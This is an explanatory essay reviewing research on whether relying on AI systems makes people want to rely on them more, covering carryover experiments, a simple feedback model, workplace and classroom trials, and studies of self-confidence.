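# How Reliance on AI Can Increase the Wish to Rely on It

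## What is a self-reinforcing reliance loop, and what would show that one exists?

People who hand a task to an AI system often hand over more tasks later. A self-reinforcing reliance loop exists when the earlier use changes the person in a way that helps cause the later use. Researchers have suggested that a loop could form because people come to trust their own work less, give up sooner when they work alone, form a habit, or lose a skill, or because a company designs its product to bring them back. The research is recent and scattered, and its terms (overreliance, dependence, deskilling, even addiction) do not mean the same thing.

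A person might start by asking a chatbot to polish an occasional difficult email. Some months later, she might run every message past it, including two-line notes to colleagues she has known for years, and worry all afternoon if she sends one unchecked. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, uses a scale for "reliance and dependency". She would probably be at the mild level, which covers people who habitually check with the AI or feel uncomfortable without it, but otherwise function as before.

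Suppose a woman uses a chatbot more and more to correct her work emails. Whether she is in a self-reinforcing loop depends on why her use has grown. She is in one if months of corrections have convinced her that her own emails are not good enough, and that worry now sends her back for more corrections. But her use could also have grown because the chatbot got better at matching her tone, or because her manager started to praise polished messages. A log of her use would look the same in all of these cases.

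Real cases have the same ambiguity. In The Atlantic's *The People Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI*, James Bedford, an educator at the University of New South Wales, said he had used language models almost daily since ChatGPT came out. When a woman on his train dropped an AirPod between the seats one evening, he noticed that his first instinct was to ask ChatGPT how to get it out. This is decent evidence that something in him had changed, but poor evidence that the change raised his use, because he then gave up AI for a month.

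### Reliance, delegation, preference, dependence

*Reliance* means using an AI system's output or action in place of one's own effort or judgment. A *delegation* is a single decision to hand over a task or choice, so a person's reliance is largely the sum of their delegations. A *preference* is what the person would pick if they could either do the task or hand it over. *Dependence* means needing the AI, which shows in how badly someone copes when it is unavailable.

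These can occur separately. An accountant can delegate most of her spreadsheets and lose only time in an outage. A student can dislike using a chatbot, wish he did not, and still be unable to pass the course without it. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour that trust affects. It defines over-reliance as excessive delegation that harms one's own capabilities. The concern is reasonable, but the definition assumes harm, so it doesn't help us find out whether there is any. The paper also notes that, as of 2026, neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals lists addiction to generative AI.

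Dependence is also hard to measure. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI. Yet even this group's average scores fell on the "disagree" side of existing questionnaires for AI dependence, most of which borrow from clinical work on addiction. The respondents used "dependence" to mean turning to a chatbot often and for everything, using it to save time, and letting it take over their learning, decisions and emotional life. Anyone claiming that dependence is rising therefore needs to say whose definition they are using.

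### Two links

A self-reinforcing reliance loop needs two causal links. Relying on AI has to change the person, and that change has to make them rely on it more later. Either link can exist without the other. If AI use weakens a student's algebra and she then drops mathematics, the first link exists, but her weaker algebra doesn't lead her to use AI more. If nervous people turn to chatbots more, but using one leaves them as nervous as before, only the second link exists. A loop with both links isn't necessarily bad, since a person might understand the whole process and endorse it on reflection.

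Most studies test only one link in the loop. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), for example, tests the first. In one of its experiments, 61% of participants who had an AI assistant said they used it mainly to get answers directly. They later gave up on problems more often than participants who had not used AI, although the groups had solved and skipped problems at similar rates beforehand. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. Rates of solving and skipping also cannot show whether the people who gave up more often would turn to the AI sooner the next time they had the option.

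Carryover experiments test whether using AI on some tasks makes people more likely to choose it for later ones. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people assigned to use AI on two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people assigned to work alone. However, they measured these choices immediately afterward and acknowledge that the difference may be mere inertia. The experiment follows the whole path from earlier use to later use, but it remains uncertain what changed in between.

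People's own accounts often contain both links in the loop, lowered confidence and a pull towards more use. One respondent in the survey by Milton and colleagues knew they could learn without a chatbot, but still said that "it feels much more intimidating to tackle a very new problem without it". Testimony like this is a sensible source of hypotheses, but the respondent can't know how intimidating new problems would have felt after the same years without a chatbot.

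### How strong the feedback is

Even if both links hold, the loop may be too weak to matter, and a little arithmetic shows how much turns on this. Suppose that a person delegates some share of their tasks each week, and that

next week's share = 20 points + 0.3 × this week's share.

The 20 points represent the delegation that would happen anyway, because of things like the kind of work the person does and how good the tool is. The 0.3 is the *feedback strength*, which is how much reliance rises in the next period for each one-point rise now. It is the product of the two links. If each extra point of delegation lowers the person's confidence by 0.2 points on some scale, and each lost point of confidence adds 1.5 points to next week's delegation, the feedback strength is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. If either link is zero, so is the feedback strength. If reliance acts through several changes at once, such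 as changes in confidence and habit, the feedback strength is the sum of their products.

With these invented numbers, reliance settles at 20 / (1 − 0.3), or about 29%. If one frantic week raises the share by ten points, three of those points remain a week later, then 0.9, then almost nothing. This is strictly speaking a loop, but it is probably harmless because the increase fades.

If the feedback strength is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the share rises from 29% to 46%, 61%, 75%, 88% and 99%, and reaches the ceiling of 100% in the sixth week. This rise depends on the 20 points as well as the strong feedback. With a feedback strength of 0.9 but only two points in place of the 20, reliance would settle at 20%. Below a strength of one, feedback multiplies the effect of other influences on reliance. A lasting improvement in the tool that directly adds one point will eventually add 1.4 points if the feedback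 strength is 0.3, and ten points if it is 0.9, provided there is room below the ceiling.

So far, falls have worked just like rises. If instead rises take full effect but only a fifth of any fall does, then at a strength of 0.3 the extra ten points from the frantic week shrink to 8.6 and then 7.4, rather than to 3 and then 0.9. A ten-point drop from a quiet week still wears off at the old speed, so the person returns to their usual share much faster after abstaining than after overusing. This is a *ratchet*, a loop that moves up more easily than it moves down. With one frantic week in every four, the person's share would, after some months, stay between about 41% and 51%, whereas the symmetrical version would return it to roughly 29% each time.

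Ratchets are plausible where a skill fades faster than a person can relearn it, an assumption examined in models of skill loss. A study that gives people AI but never takes it away will not detect one.

### Other reasons why use rises

The most obvious rival explanation is that the tool improved. AI systems improved quickly between 2024 and 2026, which gave people good reason to use them more. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem in their data. In conversations on which users had given feedback, signs that the AI might be distorting people's beliefs, judgments or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, about when Anthropic released two new models. The mix of people who send feedback may also have shifted, as may users' trust in AI, and the paper rightly draws no causal conclusion. Researchers can separate improvement from a loop by keeping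 people on the same model throughout, or by comparing long-standing users with newcomers after an upgrade. If newcomers with similar work delegate just as much from their first week, past use explains little of the delegation.

Learning is a harder alternative explanation to rule out. A user tries the tool, finds that it is good, and uses it more. Read literally, this satisfies both links of the loop, since use changed the person's beliefs and those beliefs raised later use. But the belief is about the tool and could have come from elsewhere. Someone who had read a trustworthy test of the tool would increase their use just as much without having tried it. Learning also stops raising use once the user knows how good the tool is. A researcher could therefore give everyone accurate information about the tool's performance. If learning explains the gap in use between experienced and inexperienced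 users, the gap should close. The researcher could also make the tool worse. Users who have only learned that the tool is good will use it less once they notice the decline, while those who have lost skill or confidence in their own ability may well keep using it.

Heavy users may have been different from the start. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, self-described dependent users typically turned to chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for other respondents. Their use had also typically "increased a lot", while other respondents' use had "increased a little", and they felt warmer towards AI in general. A loop would produce this pattern, but so would a population containing some enthusiasts who use AI more, like it more and find new uses for it faster. A single questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations. Following people over time only partly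 solves this problem, because stable differences between people also make this week's use an excellent predictor of next week's. A researcher could find a correlation of 0.9 from one week to the next without any feedback. Randomly assigning people to use AI or not would solve the problem. Without random assignment, researchers need measurements of the same people from before they began using AI.

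Finally, employers and peers may have come to expect people to use AI. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that some workers feel pressed to use AI even when it slows them down. businessnovinite.bg's *За да подготвите кариерата си за ерата на изкуствения интелект* describes a survey of 2,500 employees and IT leaders by the software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, in which 60% of workers felt pressure to use AI to raise their productivity. Half of employees said they relied on it too much, and 30% said they could no longer function at work without it. Some of that 30% may reflect dependence, but if a manager has doubled the workload because everyone now has AI, an employee can need the tool without having lost any ability. It would help to compare this use with use on tasks that nobody else sees, or with use after the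 expectation goes away. Pressure can also start a loop, as the frantic week did in the example. If use stays high long after a manager drops the requirement, on work where AI brings no advantage, expectation alone no longer explains it.

These rival explanations don't rule out a loop, and a strong loop would amplify all of them. One experiment could address most of them by randomly assigning people to use AI or work alone, keeping the model fixed, measuring the change that supposedly increases reliance, and, a few weeks later, letting everyone choose whether to use AI. To test the second link, it would also have to reverse the change in some people, for instance by rebuilding their confidence with honest feedback on their own work, and check whether they then use AI less.

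### A harm cycle in education

*From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI that replaces students' effort sets off a "self-reinforcing harm cycle". In this cycle, students who hand over mental work get less practice in reasoning. They overestimate what they have learned and trust the AI too much, which weakens their ability to make their own choices. This leads to anxiety, lower self-efficacy (belief that one can do the task oneself) and more dependence on the AI.

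Part of the support comes from 49 argumentative essays by International Baccalaureate students at three German-speaking schools in Switzerland, with a median age of 17. The students answered the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?", and the researchers coded their first drafts, which were written without AI. In 39 essays (80%), the student linked reliance on AI to reduced thinking. The paper does not generalise from this group because it is small and homogeneous.

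The 80% figure concerns the first link and shows only what students believe. Some of their agreement may come from the public debate rather than their own experience, since students often repeat familiar arguments when answering an essay prompt like this one. There is much less support for the return path, from the harm back to more use. Much of that path runs through emotion, which was the rarest theme in the essays. In the paper's diagram, the connection that closes the loop is a dashed line labeled as weakly evidenced.

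Two passages in the paper do concern the return path. In one, a student observes that people under stress slip easily into using AI, and Favero and colleagues interpret this as pressure feeding back into the cycle. But the student does not say that AI caused the stress. If the stress came from exams, it is an outside pressure, like the 20 points in the example above. In the other passage, Favero and colleagues state, citing earlier work, that students with low self-esteem or self-efficacy rely on AI to compensate, that avoiding challenges then lowers their confidence, and that this increases their dependence. We would also expect the first of these claims to hold if heavy users simply differed from the start.

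The paper's practical advice, that AI should support students' effort and not replace it, still holds. If replacing their effort reduces what they learn, the first link alone gives a teacher enough reason to act. Showing that the harm reinforces itself would require following students whose confidence or effort had dropped because of AI, and finding that they then chose to use it more often than comparable classmates did. One draft from each student cannot show this.

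## Does using AI make people choose it again?

Carryover experiments can show whether using a tool makes people choose it again, which the Swiss students' essays could not. Psychologists were running these experiments with search engines several years before ChatGPT came out.

### The search-engine experiments

In 2016 the psychologists Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin published three experiments that used trivia questions. They told one group to answer hard questions from memory, such as who was king of England during the American Revolution, and another group to use Google. Everyone then got easier questions, such as what a baby goat is called, and could choose whether to search. According to the abstract and publisher's summary reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading*, people who had used Google for the hard questions were more likely to use it for the easy ones,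 and they spent less time trying to remember the answer first. About 30% of them did not try to answer even one easy question from memory. The publisher gives no matching figure for the other group, so we can infer little from the 30% about the size of the effect.

According to UC Santa Cruz's *the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling*, the effect persisted even when Storm's team made Google inconvenient by having participants get off a sofa and search on an old, slow iPod touch. The convenience of a browser already open in front of them therefore can't be the whole explanation for why searchers kept searching.

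Participants also answered more accurately when they searched. In *Thoughts on the Digital Expansion of the Mind*, Storm (2019) cites the same research when observing that people often avoid the internet even when it would probably help them. If that is right, some of the extra searching may have been an improvement for people who had been too reluctant to look things up.

Feldman (2017), in *How Further Internet Use accelerates Future Internet Use*, tried to repeat the result with high-school students and found no support for it. This was his tenth-grade science project, and its abstract gives no sample size or figures. The abstract describes the outcome as the opposite of his prediction, but a null result only means that he did not detect a difference. The effect may be weaker in teenagers, or the project may have been too small to find it, so the result is only weak evidence against the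 effect.

### Two tasks with a chatbot

Yu and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent experiment for chatbots, with 592 American adults in five groups. Two groups had to prompt a chatbot, one for a pair of easy tasks and the other for a pair of harder ones. Two more groups did the same kinds of task by themselves, and the fifth filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. AI use in these final tasks was 44.5% after AI tasks and 27.7% after solo work.

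When people who used a tool choose it more often than people who worked without it, the tool may have attracted the first group, or the unaided work may have put off the second. Comparing searchers only with people who answered from memory leaves the same ambiguity. Yu and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they included a group that only answered a questionnaire. People who had worked alone chose AI about as often as that group, while both AI groups chose it more often. So using AI raised later use, and working alone did not lower it.

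The evidence for this effect is stronger for easy tasks than for hard ones. Among people who started with the harder tasks, the difference between the AI group and the solo group was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

Using AI on both of the first tasks, rather than on neither, raised later use by about 17 percentage points. That corresponds to a feedback strength of roughly 0.17, with a period of only a few minutes. A loop this weak would fade by itself, since only about three of those 17 points would remain after the next pair of tasks. This calculation is crude because using AI when told to may not affect people the way choosing it does, and the effect may grow over months of repetition, as theories of habit would predict.

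The effect may also be inertia within a short session, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. One participant reported using AI "because I was already using the chatbot". Familiarity could also explain the effect, since the AI groups had already learned how the chat window worked. The instruction to use it may also have suggested to them that the researchers would be happy to see it used again.

Other features of the study limit how widely the result applies. Every task took less than five minutes, and the participants were crowdworkers with little personal stake in the answers. The researchers counted a single prompt as AI use, even from people who already had an answer and only wanted to check it. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A faster and more capable model might produce more carryover, but it would also give people better reasons to use it again.

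### The speedup illusion

The obvious reason to return to a tool is that it saves time. In another study, Yu and colleagues asked 600 people to predict how much time short tasks would take with and without AI. They also timed 1,001 people, including some of the 600, as they did the tasks either with or without AI. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, and naming an Olympic medallist.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
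|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual time saving was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easy tasks AI made people about ten seconds slower. Much of the time went into writing the prompt, which took 48.7 seconds on average, even though 41% of prompts were copies of the task instructions. Yu and colleagues call the gap between expected and actual savings the *speedup illusion*. When the researchers described the helper as another, highly intelligent participant rather than an AI, people expected to save only about 11 seconds.

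In the carryover experiment, people who had started with AI were less inclined than the solo workers to agree that doing the tasks alone was faster, even though their few minutes with the chatbot had been slow. Yu and colleagues suggest a loop in which AI use strengthens the illusion, which then encourages more AI use.

It is hard to tell from the experiment whether believing that AI is faster leads people to choose it again, because the researchers asked about speed after participants had made their free choices. Someone who has just used a chatbot to name a medallist has a motive to say that it was quick, so the belief may have followed from the choice. A better test would be to show people their own times with and without AI, then measure whether they use it less. If they use it as much as before, the illusion of speed is not why they choose it again.

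People may also come back to AI because it makes the work easier. In the study that timed people, which randomly assigned who used AI, the chatbot lowered the average effort rating from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale, a smaller reduction than people had expected. Yu and colleagues put more weight on their other two studies, in which people who chose AI reported slightly more effort than people who did not. That comparison is weak, because people who find a task hard have more reason to ask for help with it. Using AI to avoid thinking about a dull question isn't obviously a mistake, even if it takes ten seconds longer.

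People also underestimate how often they will turn to AI. One sample said they would want AI for 20% of the easy tasks, but a different sample used it for 38%. Almost nobody said they would ask a chatbot for another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task did. What people say about their future use therefore doesn't reliably predict what they will do, which matters when an experiment measures only stated preferences.

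### Confiding in an AI or a stranger

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured stated preferences in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked participants to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. A random draw then decided which they got, regardless of their choice. After a five-minute text conversation, participants said whether they would rather discuss their next significant experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Opus 4.6, and the combined analysis covers 944 people.

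People who had talked to an AI were more likely to choose an AI for next time (70.1%) than people who had talked to a human (45.5%). The difference appeared whether people had first asked for an AI or a human.

Most participants had preferred AI from the start, so these figures do not show that AI won many people over. The numbers that Shi and colleagues give for each group show that 67.7% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had originally chosen one, as had 62.2% of those who went on to talk to a human. The preference for AI rose by about two points after a conversation with an AI and fell by about 17 points after a conversation with a person.

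These before-and-after changes need some caution because the wording of the question changed, which could have shifted the answers in both groups. The first question was about another participant and an experience the person had already described, while the second was about a "human stranger" and a future experience. Shi and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation, so they can't measure that shift or say exactly how much each kind of conversation contributed. The difference between the two groups afterwards is more reliable, and it shows that the partner that people happened to get affected which partner they wanted next.

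Shi and colleagues call this *path dependence*, meaning that early choices or accidents shape later preferences. In this case it was an accident, because the participants had not chosen their partners. The effect apparently worked in both directions, whereas in the experiment by Yu and colleagues only AI use changed people's later choices.

A likely reason for the difference is that people learned something from talking to a stranger but not from doing simple tasks alone. Participants in the task studies could already predict fairly well how long they would take without help. Many people in the conversation experiments had expected a stranger to judge them. After talking to one, they rated human partners 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale. People who had talked to an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points. If so, much of the path dependence is ordinary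 learning about an unfamiliar option.

Learning explains the other half of the task experiment less well. In that half, people used a tool that was slow on easy tasks, yet afterward they were less convinced that they were faster without it.

The experiment can't show whether the increase in AI use lasts after people go back to working alone, because no participant used AI and then worked alone before choosing whether to use it again. Doing two tasks without AI did not push people below their ordinary level of AI use, but it might still bring someone back down to that level after a period of heavy use.

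Even if conversations with AI and with people were equally likely to make someone choose the same kind of partner again, the effect could favour AI in everyday life. A chatbot is available at three in the morning, when a sympathetic stranger usually is not, so people would have more of the conversations that lead them back to AI. Shi and colleagues raise this reasonable concern, but their experiments also suggest a remedy, since one short conversation with a person seems to have moved many participants back towards people. The comparison left out friends, partners and therapists, who might have done better than a stranger in a five-minute text chat.

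### A month of daily conversations

Five minutes is a short time to change a preference, and participants answered the final question almost immediately. For a longer test, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said who they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both an AI and a human, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

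| Daily topic | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Chose a human, first day | Chose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

All three groups used ChatGPT every day for a month, but the preference for AI rose in every group except the one that discussed non-personal topics. Familiarity with ChatGPT alone therefore doesn't seem to make people want to confide in it. A general change in attitudes to AI over that month doesn't seem to explain the rise either, because it should have affected the non-personal group as well.

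The abstract makes a slightly stronger claim, that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The results from the open-ended group don't fit this well. The researchers used a language model to sort the conversations by topic, and it classed 43.1% of those in the personal group as emotional support, against 9.6% in the open-ended group. Yet the preference for AI rose by almost as much in the open-ended group (9.5 points) as in the personal group (11.6 points). Perhaps a few personal conversations are enough, or perhaps people change their minds more when they pick the subject themselves. It isn't possible to tell which from averages alone.

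The study had no group that did not use AI, so the researchers can compare kinds of AI conversation but can't compare a month of AI conversation with a month without it. The non-personal group is a partial substitute, but its members also talked to ChatGPT every day. The study also had no group that talked to a person for five minutes a day. The short experiments give reason to think that such a group would have moved towards humans, and it would have been useful to know whether that movement lasts for a month.

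Dropout is also a problem. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed 981, mostly because the others skipped tasks or surveys. Among those who remained, the personal group already favoured AI more than the non-personal group on the first day, by 31.6% to 20.2%, a wide gap for random groups of about 330 people. People who disliked discussing their lives with a chatbot may have been quicker to drop out if assigned to do so daily, and those who stayed may have been easier to persuade. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which helps but can't replace the missing data from those who left.

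Finally, wanting to confide in an AI, confiding in one and depending on one are three different things. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes a five-week trial from 2024 in which 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional matters, while 60 others carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to the AI and more satisfied with it, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence. The second group could also use AI, so the trial may have understated the effect of using it.

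Suh and colleagues checked 114 of these people a year later for problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of life. The amount of AI they had used at the outset did not reliably predict it. Their earlier motives did, especially using AI to manage feelings and difficulties. A study of 114 people could easily miss a modest link, but the result is not what one would expect if use alone strongly increased problematic use. The pattern may be different for companion products, which their makers design to encourage attachment.

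### At work and in class

Outside the laboratory, people use AI for longer and have more reason to care about the results. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, over four weeks in early 2024. The company gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send the draft with one click, edit it, or ignore it.

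Agents used the AI's drafts more over the four weeks. They sent unedited drafts in a steadily larger share of chats, while the share in which they edited a draft stayed about the same. If they had simply stopped editing, the share with edited drafts should have fallen, so it looks more like they began accepting drafts in chats where they would earlier have ignored them. The same pattern could also arise if agents stopped editing in some chats and began editing drafts they would have ignored in others. Sending a draft unedited also doesn't show that an agent failed to check it, since the agent may have read it and found nothing wrong.

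Ni and colleagues think use grew because the agents were becoming familiar with the tool. That is plausible, particularly as the agents had better reasons to use it than people who ask a chatbot to add two numbers. The drafts appeared without a prompt, and access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2%. The agents with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment used it in 39.3% of chats and gained the most in their ratings, while those with the highest ratings used it in 18.3% and saw their ratings fall. The agents who benefited most therefore used it most, as we would expect if they were delegating sensibly. But these averages don't explain why use grew.

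The random assignment can't show whether using the assistant encourages further use either, because agents without access could not use it at all. A better test became possible on 20 February 2024, when Alibaba launched the assistant for everyone. If four weeks of use had made the first group want to use it more, they should have kept using it more than equally skilled newcomers, even after the newcomers had had time to learn what it could do.

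An experiment in Chile comes closer to separating use from liking. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built a ChatGPT-based study assistant for an econometrics course and sent a random third of students three emails encouraging them to try it before their midterm exam. Among the 303 students in the analysis, the emails raised the share who used the assistant by 11 percentage points, from about half, but had no detectable effect on how useful students thought it was. Before the final exam, a new random half of the students received emails on how to use the assistant as a tutor, such as by asking it to withhold the answer and correct their attempts. These emails also raised use by 11 points, and students rated the assistant 1.4 points more useful on a ten-point scale.

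The results suggest that people come to value AI through good use rather than use alone, but the evidence is less clear than it looks. The first set of emails raised average usefulness by about half a point, but the true effect could have been anything from a slight fall to a rise of 1.4 points, which is as large as the later rise. The emails also turned only about one student in nine into a user, so the group average would hardly have moved even if those students had become enthusiasts.

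Students can also use one assistant more without relying more on AI overall. By the final exam, about 95% of students who had not received the guidance were using some general AI tool to study, and the guidance did not change that share. Some students may have moved a few questions from ordinary ChatGPT to the course version.

Gallegos has the data to test for carryover over two months. The first emails went out in late September, and the students reported their use again at the final exam, after a separate random draw for the guidance. If early use leads to later use, students who received the September emails should still have been using the assistant more before the final. The paper reports the effects of those emails only at the midterm.

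## Does relying on AI lower people's confidence in themselves?

Carryover experiments show that using AI can lead people to choose it again, but they do not show why. One common suggestion is that people lose confidence in themselves. This idea draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who held that self-efficacy comes mainly from mastery experiences, which are successes a person achieves by their own effort.

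A literature student might ask a chatbot to write the opening of a short story. The story gets a good mark, but she credits the chatbot, since the opening was the hard part. She has also missed a chance to find out that she could have written one herself. If she does this with most of her stories, she will have few recent successes of her own and may begin to doubt that she can write an opening. Starting the next story then feels harder, and she turns to the chatbot sooner. Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency*, describe essentially this sequence, in which people credit their successes to the AI, get less practice at succeeding, lose self-efficacy and then rely on the AI to compensate.

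Any of these steps could fail. The student might credit herself with the opening, much as people who look facts up online tend to overestimate what they know. Missing practice might also keep her confidence from growing without lowering it, so she would fall behind her classmates but feel no worse than before. If her confidence does fall, it may be because her writing has become worse, which would make her doubts accurate.

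### Trust minus self-confidence

Researchers have studied the final step, from low confidence to delegation, since well before chatbots. In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray published a study of people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to the automatic controls. Lee and Moray explained reliance by the difference between the operators' trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves. Operators who trust the automatic controls more than their own skill will tend to leave them on.

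On this account, whether someone delegates depends on their trust in the AI as well as their confidence in themselves. A nervous cook won't let a robot make dinner if she trusts it even less than herself, but even a confident cook may let it if she thinks the robot is superb.

Experiments with AI fit this account fairly well. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 Americans planned four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. They could choose to see advice that GPT-4 had written in advance, and did so for 81% of the events. The odds that they asked for advice were about five times as high when their confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, and about a fifth as high when their confidence in themselves was one standard deviation higher. The two kinds of confidence therefore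 had roughly equal and opposite weights, as we would expect if people in effect subtract one from the other.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found a similar pattern among 240 people who were each given 30 questions and could let an AI answer any of them. Before each choice, participants rated the AI's chance of being right and their own confidence from 0 to 100. Both ratings predicted whether they delegated, though belief in the AI was a somewhat stronger predictor.

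Neither experiment tested the effect of changing people's self-confidence. People who are good at planning parties are probably more confident about it and also need less advice, so some of the apparent effect of confidence may be an effect of skill.

### Surveys taken once

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 576 university students and found that those who reported more erosion of self-efficacy also reported more dependency on AI. This erosion statistically accounted for part of the link between dependency and both a taste for instant results and a belief that AI is effective. AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* describes a survey by Baldeo (2026) of 1,923 working adults in fields such as technology, finance and healthcare, which found that heavier users were less confident.

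Neither survey shows whether low confidence or reliance on AI came first, since unconfident people may turn to AI more. A hard year at work could also lower someone's confidence and raise their use of AI, with neither affecting the other. Zhu and colleagues asked about erosion of confidence, but a questionnaire given once can only record that people feel less capable now, or believe they used to feel more capable. Baldeo deliberately recruited people who already used AI in their daily work, through professional networks, online forums and LinkedIn. That is a sensible way to find heavy users, but it leaves out people who barely use AI, who would have made a useful comparison.

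Zhu and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with the idea that relying on AI erodes people's confidence and so makes them rely on it more. Students who believed AI was effective tended to depend on it more, and this link was stronger among those who were confident in the subject they used it for. Zhu and colleagues suggest that confident students are better at spotting where AI helps and at directing it. If so, confidence can lead people to use AI more.

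Spacing out the questionnaires helps only if researchers measure both confidence and reliance on AI more than once. Zhang (2026), in *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students*, asked 428 Chinese students about their academic self-efficacy and then, three weeks later, about their dependence on AI. Students with lower self-efficacy reported more dependence, partly because they were more stressed and found AI more useful. But Zhang measured dependence only at the end, so some of these students may have been just as dependent before the first questionnaire.

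### Following the same students

Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature at three universities in eastern China four times between February and November 2025. They measured reliance by asking whether students used AI in place of their own work, for instance to come up with ideas for a story, and confidence by asking whether students could write something original themselves.

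In each of the four surveys, students who relied more on AI tended to be less confident, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.33. These correlations alone don't show that reliance lowers confidence. Du and Yu compared each student with that student's own average, which removes stable differences between people, and then looked at whether reliance or confidence changed first.

Students' confidence predicted their later reliance on AI. When a student's confidence fell by one standard deviation relative to their own average, their reliance at the next survey was 0.28 standard deviations higher. A rise in reliance of the same size predicted a fall in later confidence of only 0.085 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

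This is decent evidence for the second link of a reliance loop, in which a change in the person leads to more reliance. But it is not an experiment, and a harsh comment from a teacher might have lowered a student's confidence in April and separately persuaded them to get more help in September.

The evidence on the first link, from reliance to lower self-confidence, is inconclusive. In Du and Yu's simulations, their study had only a 53% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.085, so they are right not to treat the result as evidence that reliance doesn't lower confidence.

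A loop of this size would have a feedback strength of about 0.02 for each trip from reliance to confidence and back, which is the product of the two links (0.085 × 0.276). Low confidence partly persists from one survey to the next, so the effect would build up a little. A rough calculation from Du and Yu's estimates suggests that if a heavier course load raised a student's reliance and kept it raised, the path through confidence would make the eventual rise about 6% larger. If reliance lowered confidence as much as their margin of error allows, the rise would be about 14% larger.

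On a five-point scale, mean reliance was 2.96 in both February and November, and mean confidence was 3.22 both times. This makes a runaway loop unlikely in this group over these months. But a weak loop could have levelled off before the study began, and one that takes years to lower confidence would barely show in nine months.

*How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* (Li, Yang and Bao, 2026) looked at a much shorter timescale. On each of 14 days of classes, 260 Chinese design students reported their AI use and their confidence in their design work. When students used AI more than usual one day, they were very slightly more confident on the next day of classes (0.043). When they felt more confident than usual, they used AI very slightly more on the next day of classes (0.059).

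Both links are positive, so they too could form a loop, but one in which people use AI more as they grow more confident. The loop would be extremely weak, since multiplying the links gives less than 0.003. The students who had the most daily hassles at the start also used AI more on average and had less confidence, and an outside influence like this can distort the results of a one-off survey. But hassles would explain only a small part of the correlations that Du and Yu found, judging by Li and colleagues' figures.

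Du and Yu asked about using AI to replace one's own work, while Li and colleagues asked about use in general, which for a design student includes collecting visual references and getting feedback on a draft. This difference may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether confidence raises or lowers the use of AI. A student who feels capable may well want more references and feedback but be less inclined to hand over the design itself.

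### What happens when people get advice at random

In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned participants to receive AI advice or not. All 300 participants planned the first and last of four events by themselves. For the middle two, 146 received AI advice and 154 did not.

Receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI. The abstract also reports that it raised their confidence in themselves, but the detailed results are less clear. Average self-confidence after the two middle events was the same in both groups. People who started one standard deviation below the average in self-confidence ended up about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without it, while those who started one standard deviation above the average ended up lower with advice by the same amount. The advice seems to have narrowed the gap between confident and unconfident people without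 changing the average, though even the evidence for this is thin (p = 0.042).

The first experiment still doesn't fit well with the idea that advice erodes confidence. The least confident people were the most likely to ask for advice. If advice eroded confidence, we would expect theirs to fall, but they were the ones who seemed to gain a little.

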